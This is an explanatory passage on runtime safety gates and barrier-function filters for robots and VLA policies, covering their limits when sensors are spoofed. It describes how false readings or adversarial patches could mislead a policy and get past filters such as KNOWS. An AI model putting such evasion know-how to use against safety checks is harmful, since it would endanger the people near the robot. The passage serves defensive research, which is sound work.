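At 20 decisions a second, a one-in-a-million risk per step adds up to about 7% in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating a region that has a high probability of containing the true state throughout the run. A fixed calculation then allows only actions that are safe for every state in that region. For example, if interval fusion places a wall between 9.8 and 10.4 metres away, the calculation would allow only speeds at which the robot can stop within 9.8 metres. All the statistical risk comes from the state estimate, because the calculation adds none.

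These results are purely mathematical, and the paper does not build or test a gate.

### When a safe and an unsafe state look alike

Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on what any gate can do with ambiguous sensor data. Suppose a robot wants to move its arm forward. In one possible state the path is clear, and in the other a person's hand is in the way. The limit is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the probability that the gate's set contains an unsafe action when the hand is there, and β is the probability that the gate blocks the forward movement when the path is clear. The term δ measures how different the two states look in the gate's data, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the data always distinguish them.

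If an attack makes the two states look alike to every sensor, δ is 0. The gate must then admit the movement equally often in both states, because it receives the same data. If it admits the movement at most 1% of the time when the hand is there, it must refuse it at least 99% of the time when the path is clear. Even with δ at 0.5, it would have to refuse at least 49% of the time when the path is clear. A more sophisticated gate would have the same limits, and more readings would not help if δ is 0 for every way of collecting data.

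The robot can stay safe even when its sensors cannot distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one. Its designers might rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance with a fence that keeps people away. The gate might also find an action that is safe in both states, such as moving the arm back, or hand over to the fallback. Of these options, only the first lets the robot move forward.

If the designers cannot rule that state out, the robot again depends on its sensors, because a gate can prevent a hijacked policy from acting on false information but cannot obtain the true information. The same kind of ambiguity limits state estimation when too many sensors are corrupt. To raise δ during an attack, the robot needs a reading that the attacker has not falsified, perhaps from another type of sensor or a different viewpoint.

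### Control barrier functions

Many gates use control barrier functions, which turn a safety rule into a limit on each command. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For an arm near a glass, h could be the distance between them minus a margin of 5 centimetres. Each command must then satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −kh

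where k is a positive constant. If k is 2 per second, the arm can approach the glass at 0.4 metres per second when h is 20 centimetres, but only at 0.1 when h is 5 centimetres. When h reaches zero, the arm can't move any closer. The filter runs the permitted command nearest to the policy's proposal, so it changes nothing when the proposal is already safe.

The method also works on much faster machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on an F-16 jet, where a program smoothly blends commands from a pilot or an AI system with safe ones.

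However, h depends on the estimated state. If a false reading puts the glass 15 centimetres too far away, the filter computes h as 20 centimetres when it is really 5, and lets the arm approach four times too fast. In a review of such safeguards, Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, points out that a barrier function does not by itself establish whether the state estimate is valid. (Or is the founder of a company, STATE16.)

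### Safe control with sensors under attack

*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combines a barrier method with a way of detecting false readings. The system has several position sensors, a LiDAR and a map of its surroundings. The attacker can falsify position sensors and add false points to the LiDAR scan, but the physical limits of spoofing equipment confine those points to a horizontal angle of about 8 degrees.

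1. For each position estimate, the program uses the map to compute what the LiDAR should see from there.
2. It compares this with the real scan and drops estimates that do not match.
3. If the scan itself looks unreliable, the program removes one sector at a time from both the real and the computed scan, and repeats the comparison until the rest match.
4. It chooses a command close to those that the normal controller would give for the remaining estimates.

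Removing a sector works for the same reason as masking a patch in an image.

The safety proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most γ in the safe region where the system starts and at least 1 in the unsafe region. If B rises by no more than c per step on average, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

1 − γ − cT

For example, with γ at 0.01 and c at 0.0001, this gives at least 98% for 100 steps but only 89% for 1,000. The certificate must allow for the largest command error that the remaining position estimates could cause. The proof also requires a successful scan match at every step.

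Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone with a LiDAR and two inertial navigation sensors. In both scenarios, the attacker shifted the first inertial sensor's position reading by 20 metres, and in the second the attacker also added a false obstacle to the LiDAR scan. The program chose the correct inertial sensor both times, and the drone avoided the obstacles. A standard controller flew into the unsafe area, but this comparison is weak because that controller used only the falsified sensor. The method is most useful as an example of how to connect resilient estimation to safe control. It needs an accurate map, and Zhang and colleagues left moving obstacles to future work.

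Camera images need a different way of bounding the error. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) studied a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from images. They assumed an attacker could change every pixel, but only by a small amount. A verification program computes the range of positions consistent with any such change, and a filter checks the steering command against the worst position in that range. If the command could eventually take the aircraft off the runway, the filter replaces it.

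In simulation, an attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected one stayed on it. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. But the images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the calculation done beforehand grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a printed patch that changed some pixels by more than the limit.

### Where VLA safety filters get their state estimate

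Several research groups added barrier filters to VLA models in 2026. The filters all require obstacle positions as input, and the source of those positions affects how well a filter might withstand an attack.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, built a filter called KNOWS for π0.5. A segmentation network outlines the objects in the camera image, and depth measurements give their positions. The filter treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is supposed to touch. To identify that object, KNOWS reads one part of the policy's attention, which tends to point to the object the robot is about to approach.

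*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS, an earlier filter that fixes the hazard's position at the start, to track a moving hazard. A vision-language model names one hazard at the start, and a detector finds it in the camera images without using the policy's attention. Depth data then give the hazard's position, and the filter tracks its movement from shifts in the image. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a simpler filter for a drone with a learned policy. This filter has no learned parts and locates nearby obstacles directly from a depth image and the drone's estimated motion.

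| Filter | Source of obstacle positions | What the filter avoids |
|---|---|---|
| KNOWS | segmentation network and depth, updated every step | everything except the object the policy attends to |
| Agarwal | detector and depth at the start, then image tracking | one hazard named by a vision-language model |
| AEGIS | detector and depth at the start only | one hazard named by a vision-language model |
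| *Aero-VPA* | depth image and estimated motion | nearby surfaces in the depth image |

These filters can prevent many collisions when the sensor data are genuine. In simulated tests with moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced π0.5's collision rate from 76% to 27%, averaged over four suites. With the obstacle's position fixed at the start, the rate was 71%. In Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, Agarwal's filter reduced the rate from 66% to 27%, compared with 36% for AEGIS. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with Agarwal's filter and 11 of 16 without it.

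KNOWS is vulnerable to attack because it uses the policy's attention to decide which objects are obstacles. If a patch makes the policy reach for a glass instead of a bowl, the attention would probably point to the glass, so KNOWS would stop treating the glass as an obstacle and let the gripper hit it. When the attention does not clearly point to any object, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle, which is safer but may prevent the robot from picking anything up.

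A separate detector avoids this failure, but a patch could mislead the detector too. Even without an attack, the vision-language model in Agarwal's tests gave a wrong name in six of 624 episodes, and the filter guarded the wrong object. Agarwal also found that shifting the protected region by 2.5 centimetres removed 8% of the filter's benefit, and by 5 centimetres removed 27%. An attacker who could shift it further would presumably do more damage. The filter in *Aero-VPA* has no network for a patch to mislead, but it would still fail if the depth image or motion estimate were false.

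Nobody seems to have published a test of a VLA safety filter with its sensors under attack. Park and colleagues describe their moving obstacles as adversarial, but the camera images in their tests were genuine. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a monitor on a VLA model with faults in how the robot carried out its commands, not in what it sensed. Zhang and colleagues and Rober and colleagues both studied attacks on sensors, but neither group used a VLA model.

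None of these VLA filters provides the full guarantee that Wan and colleagues describe. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate, although KNOWS stops the robot if it finds no safe command. When Agarwal's filter finds no safe command, it runs the policy's original command, which breaks the no-bypass rule when the robot most needs a fallback.

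### Unfinished tasks and harms outside the rules

If a patch makes the policy output one dangerous movement after another, a perfect gate will keep the robot safe by blocking them all, but the task will remain unfinished. The guarantee of Wan and colleagues covers only safety, and how often the robot completes its task still depends on the policy.

Filters can have this effect without an attack. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without the filter and in 22% when the filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm. Many of these episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision. Corrections can also put the robot in positions that its training demonstrations did not cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training on more varied demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts a whole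 action chunk at once, and in a real-world test this steered the arm around a bottle and the arm still completed its task.

A gate also enforces only the rules it contains. KNOWS protects only the space around the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still knock something over. Perception Simplex brakes for a deer that Apollo has missed, but stops intervening once Apollo detects the animal, even if the car then hits it. It also cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash. A rule about distances would not stop a robot from pouring water onto a laptop or handing someone the wrong medicine, because both movements can be free of collisions.
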